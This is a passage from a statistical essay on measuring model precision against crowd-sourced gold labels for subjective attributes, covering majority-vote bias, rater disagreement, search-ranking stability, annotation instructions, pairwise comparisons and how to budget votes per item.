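precision = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n.

The expected value of each Vᵢ is that place's yes rate θᵢ, so

expected precision = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n,

which is the average yes rate of the labelled places.

This works because the software fixes n before anybody votes. Recall is less convenient because its denominator, the number of places on the whole map that the raters call romantic, changes with the votes.

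With one vote per place, the score in the example would vary between rounds of voting with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. With three votes per place, this falls to 2.3 points if the evaluator counts the share of "yes" among all 300 votes, but only to about 3.6 points if the evaluator turns those votes into 100 majority labels. The majority vote therefore makes the score less stable than the plain average does, and it also changes what the score measures.

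Because the score is an average, a list of 100 places that each appeal to 72 percent of visitors would get the same score as the mixed list in the example, even though the first list contains no place that most visitors would reject. Disagreement among visitors also limits how high the score can go. A list made up entirely of places with a yes rate of 0.95 would score only 95 percent, so a score of 72 percent does not mean that 28 of every 100 labels are mistakes.

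### The ceiling on a perfect model

Kobren and colleagues acknowledge that their gold labels put a similar ceiling on their own results. Consider the places whose yes rate is exactly 0.66, the study's cut-off. A perfect model would label all of them. But a panel of three workers would say no to such a place if two or three of its members did, which has probability

3 × 0.66 × 0.34² + 0.34³ = 0.229 + 0.039 = 0.268.

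So 26.8 percent of these correct labels would count as mistakes, and the perfect model's precision on these places would be about 73 percent, which the paper rounds to 75. Its precision would be 66 percent with one worker per place and 78 percent with five. Reaching 95 percent would take 25 workers per place.

Kobren and colleagues argue that their evaluation is still good enough, for three reasons. The problem is minor for attributes with yes rates near 0 or 1, which include most of the factual ones. All three workers agreed on most of the place-attribute pairs in the gold set. For subjective attributes, the gold labels give a conservative estimate of the model's quality, and underestimating it is safer than overestimating it when false labels are harmful.

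The point about unanimity is persuasive for the overall score, since few contested pairs means few unfair penalties. But it also means the score contains little evidence about contested pairs. And the estimate is conservative only if the model is good. For example, a place with a yes rate of 0.60 falls below the study's cut-off, so labelling it is a mistake, yet a panel of three would approve the label 65 percent of the time. A model that labelled only such places would have a true precision of zero and a measured precision of 65 percent.

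The models in the study scored close to 95 percent against the gold labels. If every labelled place had the same yes rate, and the workers answered as visitors do, a score of 95 percent would correspond to a yes rate of about 0.865, so about one visitor in seven would disagree with each label. Yes rates surely vary between real places, but the calculation shows why 95 percent precision against panels of three does not mean that 95 percent of visitors agree with the labels.

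### Keeping only the items that raters agree on

Evaluators can also avoid contested items when they assemble the gold labels. Nie, Das and colleagues (2016), in *STEPS*, trained software at Google to infer restaurants' attributes from visitors' movements. For example, a restaurant is more likely to be romantic if people come from a theatre late on a Saturday and stay for over 90 minutes than if they visit between the supermarket and home.

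The study covered 29 restaurant attributes, including "romantic", "cozy" and "lively", with an average of 34,000 positive and 54,000 negative examples each. The labels came from other websites that collect information about restaurants, and at least two sites had to confirm each label. Nie and colleagues report no contradictions, "resulting in essentially 100% inter-rater agreement", but admit that the attributes are somewhat subjective.

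The labels probably agree completely about which restaurants are cozy because requiring two sites to agree left out many contested restaurants. People often disagree about the feel of a place, so complete agreement across all restaurants would be surprising. Some sites may also have copied from one another, or pooled the opinions of many customers before publishing a label. If the two sites behaved like two randomly chosen visitors, requiring them to agree would keep 69 of the 100 places on the invented map and raise precision from 0.72 to 0.83.

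Nie and colleagues measured how often their software gave a higher score to a randomly chosen positive restaurant than to a randomly chosen negative one. It did so 96 percent of the time for "breakfast", 89 percent for "romantic", 81 percent for "cozy" and 73 percent for "lively", where guessing would give 50 percent. The software had trouble with "lively" even among restaurants whose labels nobody contradicted. Customers' movements may reveal less about atmosphere than about breakfast. The gold set contained no restaurants that divide opinion, so these figures don't show how the software would do on them.

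Clear cases are a sensible choice for training software or checking that it works at all. But applying the resulting score to every place on a map is a problem, because the map includes places the evaluator would have dropped.

### The false positive rate has a moving denominator

The standard false positive rate is the number of labelled places that count as negative divided by the number of all places that count as negative. Changing what counts as correct changes both numbers. For example, suppose that of the map's 900 unlabelled places, 700 have a yes rate of 0.05, 100 have a rate of 0.40 and 100 have a rate of 0.66.

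| What counts as positive | Labelled but negative | All negatives | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yes rate is at least 0.9 | 60 | 960 | 6.3% | 100% |
| One random visitor says yes | 27.6 | 786.6 | 3.5% | 34% |
| Most of a panel of three say yes | 24.0 | 810.5 | 3.0% | 40% |
| Most of the population would say yes | 20 | 820 | 2.4% | 44% |

With one random visitor per place, for example, the unlabelled places contribute 759 negatives (700 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.34), and the labelled places contribute another 27.6.

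The denominator changes fairly little here because most of the unlabelled places are clearly unromantic. It would change far more for an attribute that visitors disagreed about at every place. If all 900 unlabelled places had a yes rate of 0.40, there would be 920 negatives when judged by the population's majority, but only about 568 when each place is judged by a single visitor's vote.

The choice of correct answer changes recall more than precision, and in the opposite direction. Requiring a yes rate of at least 0.9 gives the software its lowest precision, 0.40, but perfect recall, because no unlabelled place meets that standard. If the correct answer is instead the population's majority view, precision doubles to 0.80 and recall falls below one half. An evaluator should therefore calculate both scores using the same definition of a correct answer, which requires collecting votes on a sample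 of unlabelled places too.

### Why a majority vote can favour the wrong program

The choice of correct answer can change a single program's score. Resnick and colleagues prove that it can also change which of two programs looks better.

They argue that if there is no true answer and each person benefits when a label matches their own judgment, a program's value to the population is its average score against one randomly chosen person per item. Scoring against one random rater gives an unbiased estimate of this value almost by definition, but scoring against a majority vote generally does not.

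Suppose that for each item, 60 percent of people would say yes, and a program always answers "yes". The program agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. If the correct answer is instead a panel's majority vote, the program's expected score is 65 percent with a panel of three and 68 percent with a panel of five, and it approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. The score rises because a majority vote is more likely than one person to give the more common answer, and adding people to the panel increases that likelihood.

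To reverse the order of two programs, Resnick and colleagues use two kinds of item. Raters say yes to 35 percent of the items with probability 0.9 and to the other 65 percent with probability 0.3. One program always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no". Against a single rater, the program that says yes scores

0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.51,

and the program that says no scores 0.49. A panel of three turns the probability of 0.9 into 0.972 and the probability of 0.3 into 0.216. The scores become

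0.35 × 0.972 + 0.65 × 0.216 = 0.481

for the program that says yes and 0.519 for the one that says no. Larger panels widen the gap in the wrong direction, towards 0.35 against 0.65.

These scores measure agreement over all items, but the same thing can happen to precision. Suppose program A labels 100 places that all have a yes rate of 0.66, while program B labels 70 places with a yes rate of 0.95 and 30 with a rate of 0.40.

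| Gold label | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| One random visitor | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Majority of three | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Majority of five | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Majority of seven | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Majority of the population | 1.00 | 0.70 |

B's list pleases more visitors, but A scores higher once the panel has seven members. An evaluator who added raters to make the comparison more reliable would therefore reverse it. The reversal would be a mistake if the aim is for people to agree with the labels as often as possible, but right if the company has promised never to publish a label that most visitors reject, because B's list contains 30 such labels and A's contains none. Resnick and colleagues' proof depends on their definition of value, and a company may have good reasons to choose another.

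An evaluator who accepts the definition needs nothing extra to average the scores against individual raters, and more raters then reduce the random variation without adding bias. The raters still have to represent the people who will use the labels. The average also needs a baseline, such as the score that one person or a small group would get on the same items.

Where a true answer exists, as with wheelchair access, larger panels usually make the score more accurate. Resnick and colleagues simulate a program that labels 99 percent of items correctly. Half the items are positive, and the simulated raters are wrong on 20 percent of the positives and 30 percent of the negatives. The program scores 74 percent against one rater and 88 percent against the majority of five. A worse program can still outscore a better one, but only by a tiny margin in their examples. In one, programs with true accuracies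 of 74 and 64 percent score 63.1 and 63.3 percent, respectively, against a panel of three.

### When few items are positive

Disagreement is especially damaging to precision when an attribute is rare. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate how well a competent expert should expect to do when the gold label is the majority vote of other experts. Let p be the probability that the expert agrees with the majority on an item, and m the share of items whose majority label is positive. Then

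expected precision = m·p / (m·p + (1 − m)(1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of all items that the expert correctly marks positive, and the second term in the denominator is the share that the expert incorrectly marks positive. Expected recall and expected accuracy both equal p.

Suppose the majority of raters say that 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an expert agrees with the majority on 90 percent of the positive patients and 90 percent of the negative ones. The expert marks 9 of the 10 positive patients as positive, but also 99 of the 990 negative ones. Measured against the majority, the expert's precision is 9 / 108, or about 0.08. At the same rate of agreement, precision would be 0.50 if 10 percent of patients were positive and 0.90 if half were.

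An evaluator would probably reject a program with a precision of 0.08, although an expert would score no higher. The evaluator might also overlook how much better the program is than guessing by coin flip, which would have a precision of 0.01.

The formula probably exaggerates the problem for many real attributes, because it assumes that experts disagree as often about negative items as about positive ones. When a condition is rare, most patients may be obviously free of it. If experts agreed with the majority on 99 percent of negative patients and 90 percent of positive ones, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 99, and precision would be 0.48. Elangovan and colleagues also give a safer version of the formula, which allows agreement to vary between groups of items.

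### X-rays sorted by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested their reasoning on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had each judged whether an X-ray showed each of nine findings, such as an enlarged heart or a medical device in the chest. Their majority judgment was the gold label. Three other radiologists and four now-superseded AI models were then scored against it.

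The study reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The results below are for the radiologists' average and for Gemini 3, one of the models.

| Finding | Agreement among the five | X-rays | Share positive | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 to 2 | 50 | 58% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | 4 to 1 | 105 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
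| Support devices | 5 to 0 | 345 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 51% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 to 1 | 196 | 37% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 to 0 | 162 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and the model scored 0.66 over all 500 X-rays, but on the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, the model scored half as high as they did. For support devices, the model scored slightly higher than the radiologists where the five had split three to two and far lower where they were unanimous.

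Disagreement explains this pattern. When the gold label comes from a three-to-two vote, another radiologist can expect to match it about 60 percent of the time and a coin flip 50 percent of the time, so skill can raise the score only a little. Across all nine findings, the three extra radiologists matched the gold label on 63 percent of the X-rays with a three-to-two split and on 95 percent of those with a unanimous vote.

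The evidence on support devices is stronger than the evidence on enlarged hearts. About 158 of the 345 X-rays with unanimous votes on devices showed a device, but only six of the 162 with unanimous votes on enlarged hearts showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could have produced the large difference in F1 for enlarged hearts. The radiologists also disagreed much more about positives than negatives for enlarged hearts, contrary to the assumption behind the simple formula. They were unanimous on only six of the 151 X-rays with a majority for an enlarged heart, compared with about 156 of the 349 with a majority against.

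Which of two AI models appeared better also depended on how much the raters agreed. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on X-rays with three-to-two splits, but worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues report a similar pattern for text, including ratings by AI judges.

They add a much larger example of about 200,000 mammograms. The difference in F1 between a simulated doctor and an AI system was nine points where two doctors had disagreed and 89 points where they had agreed. This is weaker support than the size suggests, because the simulated doctor's answers were picked at random from the same votes that had produced the gold label, which guaranteed a perfect score on the agreed cases.

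Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts themselves do not score highly. The results for each level should include the number of items, the share of positives and the number of raters. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80 percent.

For the list of 100 places, a report of this kind could be very short:

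| "Yes" votes out of three | Labelled places |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 0 | 6 |

A reader can recover three of the five scores from these counts. Adding the top two rows gives 76 percent precision against the majority. Dividing the 47 by the total of 53 unanimous panels gives 89 percent precision on those panels. Adding up the "yes" votes gives 217 out of 300, or 72 percent precision against one rater. The reader can also see how many places the 89 percent leaves out because the raters disagreed.

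The other two scores depend on each place's yes rate, which can be estimated only roughly from three votes. About 13 of the 47 places with three "yes" votes have a yes rate of 0.66 or 0.40 and were approved unanimously by chance. With five raters per place, about five of the 36 unanimously approved places would have one of these lower rates.

Unanimous items are the best test of whether a model can do what experts can do. But for attributes like "romantic", contested places are a large part of what the software has to label, and a visitor choosing one of them can't rely much on a high score for unanimous places. Scoring against one rater at a time covers both kinds, though mistakes on contested items count for less.

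### Rankings often survive a change of raters

Research on search engines is more reassuring. Search evaluators have known for decades that people disagree about which documents are relevant to a query. Voorhees (2000) examined whether this disagreement affects comparisons of search systems in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*.

The study used queries from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a NIST slide, a primary assessor and two secondary assessors independently judged the documents for each query, and 14 assessors took part in all. Voorhees then ranked the competing systems using different combinations of the assessors' judgments for 48 queries.

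Of the documents that the primary assessor or a secondary assessor called relevant, only 42 percent were called relevant by both. With a different set of secondary assessors, the figure was 49 percent. The sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents. The re-analysis in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates that the overlap among all the judged documents was 30 percent for the first set and 35 percent for the second.

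Yet the rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A Kendall's tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means half the pairs are in opposite orders. Voorhees found an average of 0.938, so about 3 percent of pairs were in opposite orders. With 33 systems, that would be about 16 of 528 pairs. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports similar averages for a later test on question answering, with 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges' labels and 0.956 between those rankings and ones based on adjudicated labels.

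The scores did change with the assessor. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees concludes that such scores are meaningful only when compared with others on the same collection. A strict assessor who accepts fewer documents lowers every system's score, but usually doesn't change which system scores higher.

This fits with the reversals that Resnick and colleagues prove. Their programs, like A and B above, do well on different kinds of item, so a rule that changes the value of one kind favours one program over the other. If two programs make similar mistakes but one makes fewer, that one will normally win under any of the rules. Averaging over many queries also helps keep the ranking stable, because an assessor's odd judgments may favour one system on one query and another system on the next.

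*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reviews cases in which rankings are less stable. Simulated assessors disrupt the rankings when they call too many documents relevant, but not when they are too strict. Rankings may also change more when people have put a lot of work into a system's results, for example by training a classifier. In one evaluation of searches for legal evidence, correcting the assessors' mistakes greatly changed the relative scores. Software that has learned from one group's judgments may score well mainly because the assessors share that group's views. This is a reason for caution about place labels, because the software that produces them has usually learned from people's votes.

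Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment with modern search systems, many of them built on language models. Eight researchers reassessed passages for 43 queries on a four-point scale, with two researchers per query. They agreed little with the original assessors (Fleiss' kappa between 0.17 and 0.28). The average tau was still 0.897 when the sets of labels mixed old and new judgments, and 0.879 when they used only new ones. At 0.879, about 6 percent of pairs of systems are in opposite orders, roughly twice as many as in the earlier study.

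Most systems scored lower under the new judgments, some by more than others. Systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, shifted the most in rank, and some that used GPT-4o dropped significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same labels have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also consider that the GPT-4o systems may have dropped because they are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages.

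Parry and colleagues estimated how high a score could reasonably go by treating the two new assessors as a search system. They ranked the passages by the average of the two assessors' grades and scored that ranking against the original labels. It scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would predict the original assessors' judgments better than the two new assessors did, but it might not be any better at finding what a new user wants.

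## Collecting ratings: the question, the people and the number

The examples in the last section took each place's yes rate as given. An evaluator has to estimate it from votes, and the estimate depends on how the question is worded, who answers it and how many people answer. More votes make the estimate steadier, but they can't correct for a badly worded question or for raters who differ from the people who will use the label.

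### Asking raters to apply a rule or give their own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. "Prescriptive" instructions impose a definition, which raters apply whether or not they agree with it. "Descriptive" instructions ask raters for their own view. For the label "kid friendly", a prescriptive question could be "Does this café have a high chair, a changing table and room for a pushchair?", and a descriptive one could be "Do you personally feel that this café is kid friendly?"

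Suppose the café has all three, but the staff scowl at noisy toddlers. Perhaps 97 percent of raters would say yes to the question about facilities, but only 45 percent of parents would say yes to the open one. A yes rate of 0.66 on the facilities question would suggest that somebody should visit the café or rewrite the rule, perhaps because "room for a pushchair" is too vague. If the open question had the same rate, there may be nothing to correct.

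To test the effect of instructions, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20. Every rater labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Extra instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
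| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, but a short definition did not raise it at all. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about mostly the same posts as raters giving their own view, which suggests they were relying on their own opinions. So an evaluator who adds a one-line definition of "kid friendly" to a form may still be collecting opinions.

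Agreement and kappa together determine the overall mix of answers. The less common answer made up about 20 percent of votes in the group giving their own view and 17 percent in the group with guidelines. If the same answer was less common in both groups, the guidelines hardly changed the average yes rate across the 200 posts. They mainly pushed the yes rates of individual posts towards 0 or 1. An evaluator who looked only at the average could miss that the two questions measured different things.

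Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. A platform that enforces a content policy needs labels that follow the policy, while a map that shows parents the views of other parents needs labels that record opinions. Detailed rules are hard to write, and some gaps always remain. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. But written rules let outsiders see which definition a company has chosen and dispute that definition.

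Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving open whether raters should apply a rule or give their own view. Kobren and colleagues describe the general form of the Google Maps questions as whether a place has an attribute. Such a question neither supplies a rule nor asks for a personal view. A visitor without children who is asked whether a café is kid friendly might answer from personal taste or guess what parents would think, and the vote would not show which.

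### Comparing two places at a time

As with "funny" films, parents may agree on which cafés are more kid friendly but disagree on how kid friendly a café must be to earn the label. Asking them which of two cafés is more kid friendly avoids this problem.

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, combine such comparisons using the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. Every item starts with a rating of zero. If items A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

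E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Once a rater has answered, A's new rating is

R_A + k(S − E),

where S is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B, and k is the largest change that one comparison can cause. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, a café that wins its first comparison against another newcomer gains 16 points. A café that is 400 points ahead has an expected result of 0.91, so it gains only 3 points for winning but drops 29 for losing.

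Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared this method with a majority of three votes per item in simulations with 512 items and 100 raters. Comparisons did better when raters drew the line in very different places. When raters instead perceived the same item differently, or some answered at random, the two methods did about equally well with equal numbers of tasks. Comparisons did better in those cases as their number grew, but this is weak evidence for them because voting was kept at three votes per item. In a fairer test, with larger panels and the same number of tasks for both methods, comparisons still did better when raters drew the line in very different places.

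In another simulation, raters tended to mark down items with a feature that should not have mattered, such as the race of the person in a profile picture. Comparisons reproduced this bias, but less strongly than majority votes did.

The simulations count an item as positive if it is above average, which suits the Elo system because its ratings always average zero. But on a map of 500 nightclubs, roughly half would have ratings above zero for "kid friendly", even though parents might not take a child to any of them. To turn the ranking into yes rates, an evaluator would still need yes-or-no votes on places at several points in the ranking.

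Raters need to compare only a random selection of the possible pairs, of which there are 130,816 for 512 items. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 would therefore take about 13 times as many comparisons, rather than the 100 times as many needed to compare every pair.

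Narimanzadeh and colleagues checked this growth rate on 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. For each of the 820 pairs, two crowd workers judged which conversation showed more disagreement, at 20 cents per judgment. The researchers measured how well smaller random selections reproduced the result of all 1,640 judgments. The results fit the predicted growth rate, though over a narrow range of sizes. The researchers didn't collect majority votes on the conversations, so the evidence that comparisons are more accurate than majority votes comes entirely from simulations.

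### Whose yes rate it is

In the Google Maps study, recent visitors to a place supply the votes that train the model, and vetted workers supply the gold labels. The workers have shown that they are careful, but unless they have also visited the place, they must rely on evidence such as photographs and reviews. Crowd workers, whom evaluators can hire cheaply and in large numbers online, usually have the same limitation. If the model predicts that most visitors find a café cozy and the workers disagree, the model may still be right about the visitors.

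The right population depends on who will use the label. Röttger and colleagues cite a project on the harassment of women journalists that asked women journalists to label messages aimed at them. The population can be a single person, as in Resnick and colleagues' example of a course in which students grade one another's work but the professor's judgment is the standard.

The obvious people to ask about "kid friendly" are those with small children, and including everyone else can change the label. Suppose parents make up 30 percent of a café's visitors and have a yes rate of 0.45, while the other visitors have a yes rate of 0.80. The yes rate for all visitors is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.80, or about 0.70. The café would pass Google's cut-off of 0.66 even though most parents disagree with the label.

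Even votes from parents who visit the café may not represent parents in general. Those who have heard about the scowling staff will go elsewhere, so visitors will probably vote yes more often than local parents as a whole would. This matters if the label attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away.

Visitors also choose whether to answer. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 visitors would say yes and 400 would say no. If 10 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second answer, the evaluator receives 60 "yes" votes and 20 "no" votes, a yes rate of 75 percent instead of 60 percent. Asking 10,000 visitors would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 75 percent.

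Google lets users skip questions, which spares them from guessing but makes the yes rate harder to interpret. If 100 visitors see a question, 45 say yes, 15 say no and 40 skip it, the yes rate is 75 percent of those who answered but only 45 percent of those who saw it. Had everyone answered, it could have been anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. An evaluator should therefore record how many people skipped each question and offer "I don't know" as a separate answer, to distinguish people who never noticed whether the café had high chairs from people who closed the question to look at the map.

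If the evaluator recorded which group each voter belongs to, they could report a separate yes rate for parents, or give parents' votes more weight if too few of them answered. Kobren and colleagues chose not to model individual voters, partly to protect their anonymity. An evaluator could keep much of that protection by storing only a broad category, such as whether the voter came with children.

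### Scoring well with one group and badly with another

A model's score can also depend on which group supplied the gold labels. In *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*, Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) asked 72 scholars and 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate from 0 to 4 how closely pairs of concepts were related. The participants gave 7,921 ratings in all. The pairs came from general knowledge, history, biology and psychology.

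On general knowledge, the two groups ranked the pairs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. They still disagreed sharply on some pairs, such as "Arafat" and "peace", which workers rated 0.33 on average and scholars rated 2.38. On the specialist pairs, the correlation between workers and scholars from the relevant field was only 0.76. Workers rated "sexuality" and "African history" 0.60 on average, while historians rated the pair 2.80, perhaps because they knew of research connecting the two.

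Sen and colleagues then tested three algorithms that estimate how related two concepts are. On the 50 psychology pairs, the most sophisticated algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the workers' ratings but only 0.22 with the psychologists'. For each comparison, the algorithm was trained on ratings from the group it was compared with, so training it on psychologists' ratings was not enough to make it predict them well.

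The psychologists' averages came from fewer people, which may explain part of the difference. Specialists provided about nine ratings per pair, compared with about 15 from crowd workers. But specialists agreed with one another more, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Psychology was an outlier among the three fields, and the experiment doesn't show that algorithms generally do worse with experts. Still, a company that tested this algorithm only on crowd workers would have badly overestimated how useful it was to psychologists.

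Screening out careless raters doesn't solve this problem. Sen and colleagues hired workers with a record of accurate work and included four easy pairs, such as "film" and "movie", a test that 94 percent of people guessing at random would have failed. The workers who passed still differed from the specialists. An evaluator can check for such a difference on "romantic" or "kid friendly" by having both the available raters and a small sample of intended users rate the same 50 or so places.

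### How many votes one place needs

Once the question and the population are settled, the accuracy of an observed yes rate depends on the number of votes. Count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. A randomly chosen person's vote has a mean of θ and a variance of θ(1 − θ). The variance of an average of n independent votes is n times smaller, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed yes rate and the true one:

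SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / n).

Solving for n gives

n = θ(1 − θ) / SE².

At Google's cut-off of 0.66, a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.66 × 0.34 / 0.05² = 89.8, or about 90 votes.

| Votes | Standard error at θ = 0.66 | Standard error at θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 345 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Even 90 votes leave considerable uncertainty. About 95 percent of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so if a place's true yes rate is 0.66, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.76. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way would take about 345 votes. Places that nearly everyone agrees about need far fewer votes. At θ = 0.95, 19 votes are enough for a standard error of 0.05. An evaluator who has no idea of the yes rate can plan for the worst case, θ = 0.5, which requires 100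 votes for the same standard error.

Collecting this many votes for every label is rarely possible. Google Maps had about 265 million place-attribute pairs at the time of the 2019 study, so collecting 90 votes for each would have required about 24 billion votes. Kobren and colleagues instead use a model that can estimate yes rates from very few votes, or none.

### More places or more raters per place

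Evaluators often want to know a program's overall precision and not the yes rate of each place. Precision against one random rater is the average yes rate of the labelled places, and an evaluator can estimate it from N randomly chosen places with K votes each. If different people vote on each place, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of θ between places) / N + (average of θ(1 − θ)) / (N × K).

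With a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so the second term doesn't change. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one vote per place. Suppose an evaluator has 300 votes and a large map on which yes rates vary as they did among the 100 labelled places in the last section:

| Places | Votes per place | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.6 points |
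| 100 | 3 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 12 | 25 | 6.4 points |

Some experiments also favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied how often a repeated evaluation would put the same systems in the same order. One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that spreading votes over more items was better at all 15 budgets and settings it simulated, and significantly better at 14. A second extra vote on the same item helped predict how the rest of its panel would vote, but less than half as much as the first.

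The best split between items and raters per item is different when each item's yes rate matters. Suppose a place's true yes rate is 0.66 and a model predicts exactly that. The prediction will still differ from the observed share of "yes" votes by an average of 0.20 with three raters and 0.08 with 25. Adding more places doesn't reduce this apparent error, because the evaluator averages absolute differences, which can't cancel out. A real difference between two good models is therefore hard to see with only a few raters per place.

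Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of more than 107,000 online comments. From these distributions they simulated human ratings, the responses of an ideal model and the responses of a slightly worse one. They checked how many items and ratings it took to detect the difference between the two models at the usual 5 percent significance level.

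Whether it was better to spend the budget on more raters per item or on more items depended on the metric. More raters per item were generally better for mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on this metric. Another metric counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other. More items were better for this metric, because small changes in the ratings often don't change which model is closer.

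A similar pattern appears when models learn from ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on soft labels, which record the proportions of raters' answers, with 3 to 100 raters per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the point at which extra raters stop helping can differ between predicting those proportions and ranking items by how uncertain people are about them.

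### When the same people rate many items

Homan and colleagues treat the ratings of different items as independent, but a strict rater lowers the yes rate of everything they rate. Suppose the share of "yes" answers varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points. If three people rate all 100 places in the second row of the table above, the standard error of precision rises from 3.1 points to about 9. Adding places would hardly help, since the same three strict or lenient people would rate them. One vote per place is therefore good advice only if many different people supply the votes.

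Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. Their main dataset, DICES, contains 350 conversations with AI systems, and the same 123 people rated the safety of every one. They drew new raters for each conversation in one set of simulations and kept the same raters across all conversations in another. They again compared an ideal model with a worse one, made by randomly altering 30 percent of the responses.

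For mean absolute error, 1,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference in both cases, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 when the raters stayed the same. On the toxicity comments, where each group of raters had judged a batch of 20, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

Precision was much harder to measure. Pandita and colleagues calculated it from the most common answer for each item and averaged it over the possible labels. On DICES, detecting the difference took 50,000 ratings when each conversation had new raters, and 50,000 were not enough when the same raters rated every conversation.

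One hundred raters per item is not a general target, because it was the largest number that Pandita and colleagues tried and the true optimum may be higher. At that number, a budget of 1,000 ratings also covers only ten conversations. Ten may be enough to detect random damage spread across all of a model's responses, as in the simulation, but a real model may fail only on particular subjects, such as medical advice, and ten conversations could easily miss those failures.

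### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can use these results to plan a budget in five steps:

1. Write down what the votes are for. Estimating precision calls for many places, estimating the yes rate of a particular place calls for many votes on that place, and comparing models depends on the metric.
2. Fix the question and the population, then run a pilot with about ten votes on each of 25 places. Give each rater an anonymous code, so that it is possible to see who is strict and who is lenient.
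3. Estimate how much yes rates vary between places. The observed shares of "yes" vary too much, because they include chance differences in who voted. If p is the observed share for a place with K votes, subtract the average of p(1 − p) / (K − 1) from the variance of the observed shares.
4. Use the formulas above to choose the number of places and votes. For a comparison of two models, resample the pilot ratings with different splits and see which one detects the smallest difference that would matter. Keep enough items to cover the subjects on which a model might fail.
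5. Limit how much any one person contributes, and allow for people who don't answer. In the Twitter experiment, for example, Narimanzadeh and colleagues allowed each worker at most 50 comparisons.

Suppose a map company can collect 3,000 votes on "kid friendly". The pilot uses 250. If yes rates vary as on the invented map, one vote on each of 500 randomly chosen labelled places will give an estimate of precision with a standard error of two percentage points. The remaining 2,250 votes are enough for 90 on each of 25 places that seem close to the cut-off. If one parent in ten answers, the company will have to ask parents about 30,000 times.

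## Estimating the yes rate from a few votes

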